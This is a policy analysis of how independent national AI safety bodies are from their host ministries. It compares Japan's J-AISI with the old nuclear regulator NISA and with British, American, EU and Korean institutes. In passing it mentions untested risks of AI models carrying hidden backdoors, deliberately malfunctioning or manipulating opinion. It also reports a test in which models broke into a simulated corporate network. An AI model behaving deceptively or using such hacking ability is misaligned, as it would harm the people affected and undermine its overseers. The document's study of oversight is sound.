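Some of the new staff would come from ministries on secondments of one to two years. The Cabinet Office planned 13 of these and started asking ministries in February 2026 for officials to arrive between April and July. Five would write safety guidelines for fields such as healthcare and finance and study how to certify AI systems. Three would work on security, one would deal with foreign institutes and another would survey how people use AI. The remaining three would help with J-AISI's planning, accounts and personnel and its dealings with ministries and companies.

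Thirteen people would be about a fifth of a staff of 60, a much smaller share than METI's generalists must have had in NISA's management. They would also come from many ministries. An official on loan from the health ministry has no reason to worry about METI's AI policy when writing a guideline on medical AI, although the health ministry has policies of its own. METI's influence would depend mostly on who took the three posts in planning and administration, which the plan does not assign to a particular ministry.

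Postings at J-AISI are even shorter than those of the METI officials who passed through NISA. The Liberal Democratic Party wanted the rotation because every ministry needs some people who understand AI safety, and J-AISI could train them. This benefits mostly the ministries, and J-AISI loses each official at about the time the training has made them useful.

J-AISI has hired mainly researchers and engineers for its other new posts. According to the annual report, this is difficult because AI specialists are scarce worldwide and public-sector pay is limited. The party had proposed letting J-AISI pay more than civil service salaries. If the government does not allow that, secondments will be the easiest way to reach 60 staff.

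### Money that passes through METI

The government has greatly increased J-AISI's funding. The April plan lists 380 million yen from the supplementary budget for the 2024 financial year and roughly 23 times as much, 8.8 billion yen (about $55 million), from the one for 2025. A supplementary budget is extra money that the Diet approves during the year, often for a limited purpose.

According to METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), a programme document from January, the Cabinet Office transfers part of the new money to METI, which pays it to IPA as a grant. J-AISI then hires companies to do much of the work. Because METI wrote the programme and passes on the money, it could influence both what J-AISI does and how much it can spend. But the Cabinet Office provides the funds and could object if METI used them for something else.

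METI's targets for the programme require J-AISI to produce a guide and a testing tool for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. J-AISI must also publish three datasets and a program for evaluating AI, and design a scheme for certifying AI systems. These outputs would be useful and are easy to count, but METI set no target for how many models J-AISI should test or how thoroughly. J-AISI could therefore meet these targets without examining any advanced models.

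There is no evidence that METI has used money to punish J-AISI or NISA. The more immediate danger is that J-AISI's money will run out, because the 8.8 billion yen is a one-off sum and a laboratory that tests new models needs engineers and computing power every year. The Liberal Democratic Party therefore asked for regular grants from both METI and the Cabinet Office, and in April the Cabinet Office was still considering the request.

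### A neutral body with a growth target

In its April plan, the Cabinet Office describes J-AISI as a "public third-party body" that checks the safety of AI from a specialised and neutral standpoint. It also proposes that the institute's purpose be to make Japan "the easiest country in the world to develop and use AI" by holding the information and technology needed for trustworthy AI.

The plan goes on to say that J-AISI's missions are to help good AI products spread, to use international standards to make Japan's AI industry more competitive, and to help prevent AI from endangering lives, property or national security. Only the last mission would make sense for a body concerned solely with safety. The statement of purpose was a draft, but J-AISI had already described its future work in almost the same words in the annual report.

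METI was more direct in its January programme document. It wanted to strengthen J-AISI to encourage companies to use and develop AI, and "to increase private investment in AI". A diagram shows J-AISI's guides, tools and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) leading to higher private investment. METI worried that an AI accident nobody could explain might discourage companies from using the technology.

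Honest safety tests can increase investment, because a hospital will be more willing to buy a diagnostic system that someone competent has tested. The two goals are compatible as long as J-AISI finds that products are safe or can be repaired. But if it finds a serious danger in a product that many companies already use, a public warning would protect people and reduce investment, at least for a while. J-AISI's purpose and missions do not specify which goal comes first in that case.

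NISA's position was better in this respect because, although its minister had to promote nuclear power, NISA itself did not have to increase the number of reactors. J-AISI's own purpose includes the growth goal, so its staff could favour growth without pressure from METI and still be doing what the government asked.

METI also supports the companies whose products J-AISI might test. *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ* (Tsuruoka, 2025), slides from METI's AI industry strategy office, presents AI as a chance to reduce Japan's dependence on foreign digital services, on which the country ran a deficit of 6.7 trillion yen in 2024. Since February 2024, when J-AISI opened, METI's GENIAC programme has helped developers obtain the computing power to build their own models. If J-AISI found that one of these models gave useful advice on making a weapon, the result would embarrass the ministry as well as the developer.

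In December 2025, Takaichi told Ryosei Akazawa, the minister in charge of METI, both to work with the minister for AI strategy on building up J-AISI and to get a Japanese general-purpose model developed for robots and other machines. His position was close to that of METI's ministers before 2012, except that he could not license a model or order a company to withdraw one.

Since August 2025, IPA has also been responsible for financing chip and AI businesses on the government's behalf, and the law lets it guarantee loans. The main recipient so far is Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make cutting-edge chips in Hokkaido. METI selected Rapidus for support in November 2025, and IPA agreed to buy shares worth 100 billion yen, more than eleven times J-AISI's supplementary budget. The terms include a special share with a veto over important decisions.

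J-AISI tests AI models, not chips, so the Rapidus investment creates little direct conflict. But if Japanese companies train and run fewer models, Rapidus will have fewer customers and IPA's shares in it will be worth less. The conflict would be much more direct if IPA invested in a company whose models J-AISI tests, because IPA's president would then be responsible for both the investment and the office whose findings could lower its value.

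### What J-AISI has done

Most of J-AISI's work is guidance. It has published a guide to what a company should check when evaluating an AI system, and another on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In March 2025 it added detailed procedures to the second guide after trying them on a prototype. It has also catalogued known attacks on AI systems and suggested how companies should respond when an AI system goes wrong.

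In September 2025 J-AISI released software that companies can use to run the tests in its guides and made the code free for anyone to adapt. About ten AI companies then joined a group to discuss improvements. Another project brings developers together to build safety benchmarks for language models. More than 30 organisations take part in trials of AI safety in robotics, healthcare and other areas.

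J-AISI also led work on joint testing in the international network of institutes, including an exercise on how to evaluate models in different languages. This is a useful speciality because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Japanese, and an American developer may not notice.

On 29 October 2025 J-AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. The two agreed to share information on evaluating models, develop tools and benchmarks for measuring capabilities and risks, and exchange views on where the technology is going. The Cabinet Office's summary does not mention access to models before their release. In April, however, the Cabinet Office hoped J-AISI would later test new products from companies with such agreements.

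Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Takaichi on the same day. She thanked him for the company's cooperation with J-AISI and its support for Japanese start-ups, and said she hoped for more investment in Japan, such as development offices. Prime ministers should raise investment with visiting chief executives, but the government's interest in Anthropic's money is a reason to soften criticism of a bad test result. So is J-AISI's need for the company's goodwill in order to learn about its models.

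### What it could not do

In April 2026, the Cabinet Office wrote that J-AISI lacked the resources to develop its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations, whereas foreign institutes had dedicated computers and tested advanced models before release. J-AISI did not examine models for hidden backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to manipulate people's opinions. The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of staff and money, and concluded that J-AISI had ended up producing only guides for companies.

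By this account, other organisations had done much of the technical work that J-AISI published. The National Institute of Informatics built a dataset for making the output of Japanese language models safer, and J-AISI supplied it to other countries under its own name. J-AISI hired NEC and other contractors to develop a tool that automatically checks whether an AI system gives harmful answers. The Cabinet Office added that J-AISI was supposed to be at the centre of Japan's research on AI safety but could not direct the national institutes that did this research.

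The Cabinet Office was arguing for a bigger institute and a larger role for itself, which gave it a reason to describe J-AISI as weak. Some of the criticism is also a matter of emphasis, since public bodies often hire contractors to write software and J-AISI's staff may still have decided what the tool should measure. But J-AISI's own annual report is compatible with the main point, because it lists acquiring "the ability to evaluate for itself" as future work.

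The supplementary budget is meant to change this. It includes money for test methods, research on robots that work alongside people, and a study of how J-AISI could examine advanced models in advance. Under the April plan, J-AISI would first build a test environment and later use it, eventually to check whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. J-AISI was therefore preparing to start the kind of work its British counterpart had been doing for more than two years.

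NISA knew less than the utilities, but it could use its legal powers to inspect their plants. J-AISI has no such powers and relies on developers for access, on contractors for tools and on discussions with companies for much of its knowledge of what to test. NEC, one of its contractors, also sells AI systems. None of these companies controls J-AISI the way the utilities came to control NISA through decades of lobbying, and there are many more of them than there were utilities. But an institute that cannot check a developer's figures has to trust them, as NISA trusted the accepted method for estimating tsunamis.

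METI matters less here than in the other lines of control. It has not withheld technical knowledge or models from J-AISI. It shares responsibility with the rest of the government for opening the institute without the means to test anything and leaving it that way for two years.

### What J-AISI publishes

J-AISI publishes a lot, and there is no known case of METI or the Cabinet Office blocking a publication. This is weak evidence of independence, because guides and free software rarely upset anybody. A better test will come when J-AISI examines a well-known model and finds something bad, but it had hardly begun that kind of work by the middle of 2026. No published rule appears to guarantee that it may release such a result if a ministry or the developer objects.

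J-AISI and METI also jointly provide the secretariat for the committee that revises the government's AI guidelines for businesses, which METI and the communications ministry issue. A working group has been revising the guidelines' section on risks since August 2026. IPA published minutes of the group's meetings but withheld the secretariat's explanatory papers for all three, according to *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

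The minutes record only what the experts said about the secretariat's proposals. Without the papers, outsiders cannot tell whether METI or J-AISI left out a risk before the experts saw the list. There are reasons to withhold the papers, since drafts may change a great deal and companies could mistake an early list of risks for official policy. Publishing the minutes is still more open than NISA was about its talks with TEPCO.

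### The AI Act of 2025

The Diet passed Japan's first general law on AI on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. Its official name refers to promoting the research, development and use of AI. According to the Cabinet Office's page on the law, the reasons for it were that Japan was behind other countries in developing and using AI and that many people were worried about the risks.

The Act set up an AI headquarters of the whole cabinet, led by the prime minister, and required a national AI plan. It gives the government few means of dealing with a dangerous product. Under Article 16, the state collects information on AI, analyses cases in which improper use has violated people's rights, and can then give companies guidance and advice. Under Article 7, the government asks businesses that use AI to cooperate with its policy. The Act has no penalties, so a company can ignore the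 advice or refuse to answer questions.

Another article calls for guidelines on the proper use of AI, which are also voluntary. A Cabinet Office summary of the draft guidelines assigns J-AISI the technical evaluation of AI models. Under the April plan, J-AISI was also to support Article 16 investigations, for example into deepfakes or discrimination in hiring. Under the present law, it can therefore advise officials, whose own powers are limited to giving advice.

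Some companies did not cooperate with a government investigation under Article 16, according to an official outline quoted in 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). The outline does not name the companies or the investigation.

### The proposed penalties

In October 2026 the Cabinet Office set up a working group to reconsider the law. Its seven members include professors, lawyers, the head of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs it. At the first meeting, on 28 October, members thought that voluntary information-gathering worked in some areas but not in others, and one suggested that it might be time to make some disclosure compulsory. The minutes do not name the speakers. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) describes this meeting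 and the next, on 11 November, where six AI companies gave their views.

The companies wanted different rules. Anthropic's Japanese branch thought voluntary measures were not enough and supported binding rules for the most advanced developers, including a risk report every six months. Google asked the government not to impose duties before a product's release. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, wanted foreign companies to face the same rules. The Cabinet Office published papers from four of the six companies and withheld those from OpenAI and the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Even so, the public learned more about the industry's views than it usually had in NISA's time.

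On 18 November the working group circulated an outline of its conclusions. It covers providers of highly capable AI that someone could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, or that might itself behave in unexpected and seriously harmful ways. Foreign services would be included if enough people in Japan used them. The outline has five parts:

- Providers would have to take measures to keep their AI safe.
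- They would have to report serious harm and answer the state's requests for information.
- The state could recommend safety measures and then order them.
- Providers that broke the reporting rules or defied an order would face penalties.
- J-AISI would have a larger role.

The outline calls these penalties indirect. A company would not be punishable simply for having poor safeguards. The government would first have to notice the problem, work out what the company should do instead and order it to do so. This avoids punishing companies for honest mistakes in a new field, but it makes the law depend on the government's technical knowledge, and J-AISI is the obvious source of that knowledge. If J-AISI missed a danger, or found one and kept quiet, the government would probably not issue an order, and nobody would be punished.

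The outline rejects regulating the development and use of AI as such, and says the government's policy of promoting AI and making Japan more competitive does not need to change. It does not set a capability level at which the duties would begin or explain what J-AISI's larger role would be.

On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill that the government planned to finish soon and submit to the Diet, according to Jiji Press in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). Companies could face inspections of their premises and fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), and individuals could face up to a year in prison, according to Faisal (2026) in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*. These figures come from a small technology news site and may change before the bill reaches the Diet. The fine would be trivial for the largest developers, so the inspections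 and the threat of prison would probably matter more to them.

The government had planned to announce its full reform by the end of 2026, according to IT之家's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施，拟修订法律应对拒不配合的恶意企业* (2026), which cited Kyodo News. The working group does not appear to have published a final report by early December, and the bill existed only in outline.

### Who would give the orders

The November outline gives "the state" the power to issue orders but names no minister or agency. This is the most important gap in the proposal for comparing J-AISI with NISA.

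The prime minister or a minister in the Cabinet Office seems the most likely choice to sign orders, because the Cabinet Office administers the AI Act and runs the working group. METI's minister could not then block an order directly. But J-AISI would still be in IPA, so METI would oversee the people whose findings the order was based on. The minister who signed the order might also have divided loyalties. In November 2026 Toshiharu Furukawa was both the minister for AI strategy and the digital minister, responsible for spreading digital technology through the government.

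If the law gave the power to METI's minister instead, Japan would rebuild much of the arrangement it abolished in 2012. One minister would fund Japanese models, oversee the institute that tested them and decide whether to order their developers to make them safer. The law would still be weaker than the one NISA enforced, because the proposal does not require a company to get a licence before releasing a model.

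J-AISI itself could also receive some of the powers, perhaps to demand information or inspect premises. It would then be partly a regulator, and the lack of any law protecting its director or budget would matter much more. The phrase "a larger role" could mean this, or little more than extra technical advice.

The table compares NISA in METI with J-AISI as it was in December 2026, before any change in the law.

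| Line of control | NISA | J-AISI | How real the difference is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Civil servants, about two years each | One director since 2024, also a Sompo executive | Real: her career does not depend on METI, but she has a tie to industry |
| Staff | METI rotated generalists every two or three years | About 30 people, with 13 secondments planned from several ministries | Partial: METI has a smaller share, but postings are even shorter |
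| Money | Part of METI's budget | Grants to IPA through METI, some of the money from the Cabinet Office | Small: METI still plans spending and passes on funds |
| Mandate | Nuclear and industrial safety, under a minister who promoted nuclear power | Safety, with growth in AI development and use as part of its own purpose | Real, and worse for J-AISI |
| Expertise and information | Power to inspect, but the utilities knew more | No power to inspect, and little capacity to test models in April 2026 | Real, and worse for J-AISI |
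| Publication and decisions | METI's minister held the power to license and order | No orders to block, and no known rule protecting unwelcome findings | Real: METI has less to block, but outsiders would find it harder to notice |

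## AI safety bodies under other governments' industry and technology ministries

J-AISI has published few findings that METI would want to stop. The British and American bodies have tested many more models, the European Union's AI Office can penalise developers, and South Korea has written its institute into law. Their records are better evidence of what a host ministry does when a safety body has unwelcome findings.

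### The British institute and its two hosts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent most of its first three years as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was meant to attract AI companies to Britain and get businesses and public services to use more AI. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's reorganisation moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. By September the Cabinet Office was announcing the institute's appointments (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). AISI's website still named the old department as its parent in December, but the page is probably out of date.

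The institute has no founding law, so a government can move, rename or close it without asking Parliament. No statute gives its leaders a fixed term or limits the reasons for replacing them. In April 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office listed Adam Beaumont as director. By November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. New leaders often arrive when a body moves to another department, so the change alone is not a sign that ministers disliked a test result.

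The institute's leaders also move between safety work and general AI policy. Leung became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce on the same day that she became vice-chair of the institute. Ollie Ilott leads the taskforce, which has growth among its aims, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). He was the institute's first director. Like a METI official who passed through NISA, a director who hopes for a job like Ilott's has a reason not to annoy the people who make the appointment. But Ilott also knows what the institute's tests can find, while METI's energy planners did not have that knowledge of NISA's work.

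The AI Security Institute's directors can address the prime minister directly. On 29 November they wrote to Andy Burnham, and both his office and the institute published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). NISA's director-general worked under METI's minister and had no comparable public way to bypass him.

The institute is by far the largest of the national bodies. According to the Japanese government's comparison, it had more than 200 staff, about 90 of them technical specialists, and was aiming for 300. Some came from universities and others from Google and OpenAI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that they accepted lower salaries than companies pay. Many could presumably go back to the industry, so the prospect of returning to a developer might affect their judgement more than the prospect of returning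 to a ministry.

The government funds the British institute. According to ABC News, its budget is about eight times the American centre's $10 million a year, which would put it at roughly $80 million. Ministers could cut this budget, but they have mostly increased it.

The institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government announced plans for AI security that included changes to legislation and a new way of responding to incidents. If the institute gained legal powers while keeping its present status, a minister would have much more to gain from controlling it.

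### From safety to security in Britain

On 14 February 2025 the technology department renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In its announcement, the government linked security with economic growth and said the institute would not deal with freedom of speech. It also created a team to study the criminal use of AI. Japan's Cabinet Office describes the change as a shift in focus from the transparency, robustness and reliability of models towards their possible use in crime and in cyber or chemical attacks.

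This is the clearest case of the British host department changing the institute's mandate. The department could prevent a report on biased hiring software by telling the institute to study something else, without having to suppress any findings. But a small institute has to choose what to study, and there are good reasons to put biological weapons ahead of biased software, particularly when other British regulators already deal with discrimination. The new name also brought Britain's language closer to that of the Trump administration, which had taken office a month earlier and was hostile to much of what it associated with AI safety.

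The institute's research stayed broader than its name suggests. In July 2025 it and its Canadian counterpart announced the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems in line with human values and under control. The Japanese government puts the fund at about 3 billion yen. The institute has also run large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, which it published in the journal *Science*. This work suggests that its department was willing to pay for research that might reflect badly on AI.

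### Does a finding about OpenAI test independence from a British ministry?

The institute publishes results that developers might prefer to keep quiet. By the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 advanced systems, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Another AISI study found that models whose files anyone can download were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, down from the six to ten months it had measured during most of 2025.

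On 1 December 2026 AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which tested whether OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network unaided. The network had proper security and no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their defences now.

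The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result measures the models' capabilities rather than what a paying customer could get them to do. Nobody was defending the network, and the institute acknowledged that a setup error had initially given the models more access than intended.

OpenAI is American, which makes the report a weaker test of independence than it first appears. METI was tempted to protect Japanese utilities that it dealt with every day and whose electricity it needed. A British minister has a smaller stake in OpenAI's reputation. In July 2025 the technology department signed an agreement with OpenAI that covered possible investment in British data centres, and the institute depends on the company's goodwill for access to its next model. Both gave officials an understandable reason to spare OpenAI bad publicity.

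The institute's report was alarming, but OpenAI may not have minded it. The company had already given both models its own highest rating for cyber risk, and the institute concluded that the evidence supported that rating. A public warning about hacking also suits a government that wants companies to spend more on their defences.

A report that found OpenAI's own assessment wrong would be better evidence of independence from the industry. The best evidence of independence from the host ministry would be a bad result for something the government was promoting, such as an AI system it was about to introduce across the health service. A finding against Google DeepMind would fall between the two. Google owns DeepMind, but the company began in London, still has its headquarters there and is the nearest thing Britain has to a national champion in advanced AI. The institute recently expanded its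 research agreement with the company.

The December report, published five months after the institute moved to the centre of government, still shows that neither the Cabinet Office nor the prime minister's office stops every unwelcome finding about a company that Britain wants to attract. J-AISI has published nothing comparable.

### The American centre and the Commerce Department

The US Department of Commerce exists to help American business. In June 2025 its secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which stayed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI's new role was to be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI (NIST, 2025).

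The change of task was larger than in Britain. In March 2026 the centre's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, presented five priorities (NIST, 2026). The first was to support the spread of AI through the American economy. The second was to encourage other countries to adopt American AI, whereas NISA never had a target for exporting reactors. The third was to follow the competition with China. Only the last two, the secure deployment of American AI and its protection from adversaries, would be obvious tasks for a safety body.

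MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under another name, and some of the work did continue. The centre kept its agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and in late 2026 it was asking for comments on a draft guide to evaluating how much AI adds to people's abilities. But before the change it had published joint tests of American models with the British institute, while afterwards all the evaluations of named models on NIST's list of the centre's publications were of Chinese models.

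The centre has no power over companies, and the secretary could reorganise it because no law prescribed its form. In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) drafted a bill that covered the centre's director and a possible study of the centre's funding and authority. The study would consider whether to make the centre an agency of the Commerce Department or move it into one of the department's existing agencies, so it would stay in the department either way.

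### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the centre, but he was out within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department had picked Chris Fall while it was still bringing Burns in. An official thanked Burns and explained only that the department had changed its mind.

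According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials removed Burns after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was then in a dispute with Anthropic and had declared it a risk to the military supply chain because the company would not let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose.

Burns's time at OpenAI does not seem to have been the problem. If the Post is right, he lost the job because of a quarrel with one company. He had not been in the job long enough to produce a finding that anyone could object to. The White House had no published rule against appointing people who had just left a developer. Such a rule can be sensible, and the Japanese government tried something similar with its three-year guideline for NRA commissioners.

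Fall resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over the centre while continuing to run NIST, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Even NISA's directors-general served about two years on average.

In August 2011, five months after the Fukushima accident began, METI's minister, Banri Kaieda, announced that he was replacing the head of NISA, Nobuaki Terasaka, and two other senior officials. Terasaka had led the regulator through a disaster, whereas Burns had barely started work. If the Post is right, Burns's removal is a clearer case of politics deciding who may lead a safety body, although the pressure came from the White House rather than the host.

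### How the White House took over

President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June 2026. The order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to design a secret process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order rules out any compulsory licence. The three agencies must consult the Commerce Department but do not need its agreement.

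A week later, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director at the White House, told the centre to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while the government carried out the order. They were worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises it. The concern is serious, since a detailed report on what a model can do could help an attacker choose one, but it does not explain why the centre could not publish a shorter version, as the British institute does.

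In a letter dated 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked for publication to resume as far as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help researchers and companies, and praised the centre's reports on weaknesses in Chinese models. He addressed the letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and sent only a copy to Lutnick, whose department housed the centre.

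Lutnick had invited both of Budd's addressees to help manage the centre about two months earlier, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. In October the administration planned to have three senior officials from the centre report to the two men. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the government made decisions about AI.

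Critics of the move told ABC News that the White House might tone down the centre's findings to please the industry, while others hoped the centre would gain influence and perhaps money. Both could turn out to be right. The Commerce Department clearly did not protect its centre from the White House, and may not have tried. A minister who has never promised to leave a safety body alone is in a weak position to ask a president to do so.

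Officials above the centre chose even its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which it took in autumn 2026. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and in October the State Department ordered its staff to use the new term in emails, speeches and job titles, according to *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026).

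### What the centre still publishes

The centre has published some research since the June instruction, although ABC News reported in November that it had stopped. NIST's list includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released a week after the instruction, and another of GLM-5.3, which came out in August. The centre has also published advice on preparing for accidents during the training and testing of AI.

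As far as the list shows, the centre stopped publishing reports on individual American models. This fits its priorities well, because a bad result for a Chinese model helps persuade other countries to buy American, while a bad result for an American model makes that harder. A published finding against DeepSeek or Z.ai is therefore almost no evidence that the centre is independent of a department that wants American companies to win.

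Part of the pattern has an innocent explanation. Anyone can download these Chinese models and test them without the company's permission, whereas American developers give the centre access to unreleased models on conditions that probably include confidentiality. But the British institute depends on similar voluntary access and still published its results on OpenAI and Anthropic. The difference seems to come more from the two governments than from the companies.

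Outsiders have learned little about the new arrangements. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House refused to give important documents about the voluntary testing scheme to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group. The group had sued for the documents and reached an agreement in September.

### The European Commission's AI Office

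Of the four bodies, the AI Office most closely resembles NISA, because it works on enforcing binding rules from inside an organisation that also promotes the industry. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set it up by a decision in January 2024. It is part of the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), which is roughly the Commission's technology ministry.

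The European Commission turned DG CONNECT's directorate for AI and digital industry into the AI Office and kept its director, Lucilla Sioli. The office began with separate units for AI safety, for regulation and compliance, for innovation, and for excellence in AI and robotics. Promotion and enforcement therefore shared a head one level lower than in Japan, where NISA and METI's energy planners had different heads even though NISA was formally attached to the energy agency.

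The promotional work is substantial. In April 2025 the Commission announced a plan to make Europe a world leader in AI. Japan's Cabinet Office lists the plan's five parts as computing infrastructure, access to good data, adoption in important industries, skills, and simpler compliance with the rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of DG CONNECT, has "tech sovereignty" in her title, so she is expected to help European companies depend less on the American companies her officials regulate.

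The office's powers come from the EU's AI Act of 2024. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have had to document how the models work and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act allowed the Commission to enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, and gave companies until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

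Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A large developer could be fined billions of euros, far above the maximum in the Japanese proposal. Unlike NISA, which could examine a reactor before the operator was allowed to build it, the Commission cannot license models in advance, so a developer can release one in Europe without prior approval.

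The Act also resembles Japan's old nuclear law in who holds the legal power. Article 88 gives enforcement powers to the Commission, which entrusts the tasks to the AI Office. Similarly, NISA did the regulatory work, but the law named METI's minister as the competent authority. To fine a company, the AI Office needs a decision from the Commission, which may be negotiating with the same company over a data centre.

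In other ways the office is better protected than NISA was. The Commission's members decide collectively, so Virkkunen could not block a fine by refusing to sign it, although her opinion would have a lot of influence. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the office to a dangerous model, which makes it harder to ignore a problem quietly, as NISA did with the late earthquake checks. Companies can challenge fines in the EU's Court of Justice, though this protects the companies more than the office.

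The office's director is a senior Commission official with no special protection under the AI Act. The Commission initially planned for about 140 staff and pays for them from its own budget. Part of the money comes from the Digital Europe programme, whose main purpose is to spread digital technology. The Commission decides what to publish. The Act requires it to respect trade secrets and imposes no general duty to publish its evaluations.

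The best evidence of how the Commission balances the two goals concerns a different part of the Act, the rules for AI in high-risk uses such as recruitment. In November 2025 the Commission announced that it would delay these rules by 16 months. Companies had complained, correctly, that the technical standards were not ready, and there is no benefit in enforcing rules that nobody knows how to follow. But the Commission was also trying to make Europe more competitive. An organisation with both goals can have a good and a bad reason for the same delay, and outsiders will have trouble telling which mattered more. The package containing the delay also proposed giving the AI Office more systems to supervise, so it did not only loosen regulation.

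By December 2026 the powers over general-purpose models had been in force for only four months, too short a time to produce a record like the one investigators had for NISA. Most of the companies concerned are American, so strict treatment of them would be weak evidence that the AI Office is independent of a directorate-general that wants European alternatives, just as the British report on OpenAI is weak evidence of independence from a British ministry. A decision against Mistral, the French developer, would be more informative. The Commission may also be tempted to treat American companies leniently, since the Trump administration has threatened trade measures over European digital rules. The AI Office would face that pressure wherever in the Commission it sat.

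### South Korea's institute inside ETRI

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state laboratory under the Ministry of Science and ICT. As with J-AISI in IPA, there is a public agency between the safety body and the ministry. Unlike IPA, ETRI develops AI technology itself, so the safety institute's staff have colleagues who know how the systems work and whose own projects could do badly in a test.

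South Korea's science ministry is supposed to build up the country's AI industry. In August 2025 it chose five groups of companies, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage and NC AI, to compete for state support in developing Korean models. A month earlier, President Lee Jae-myung had appointed Bae Kyung-hoon, then head of LG AI Research, as science minister. The ministry's ties to such companies resemble METI's ties to the utilities much more closely than any British department's ties to OpenAI do. If the Korean institute found a serious danger in one of these companies' models, the finding would embarrass a company that the ministry had chosen and funded.

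The institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, was a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University. Like J-AISI's Akiko Murakami, he had built his career outside the ministry. But he led a unit of ETRI, whose president is chosen through a research council that is also under the science ministry. ETRI employs the institute's staff, initially planned by the ministry at about 30, and most of the institute's money is public research funding.

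South Korea's AI safety institute has a clearer legal basis than the British, American or Japanese ones. Article 12 of the country's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, allows the science minister to operate such an institute and lists its tasks, including analysing risks and researching ways to evaluate safety. The article does not require the minister to keep the institute open. It also does not make the institute independent, and mostly confirms that it belongs to the ministry.

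The same minister enforces the Act. Developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power must identify and reduce risks and report the results to the ministry. The ministry can investigate suspected violations and order companies to stop or correct them. A company that disobeys can be fined up to 30 million won, around $20,000, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The institute has none of these powers, but the ministry would naturally turn to it for technical advice.

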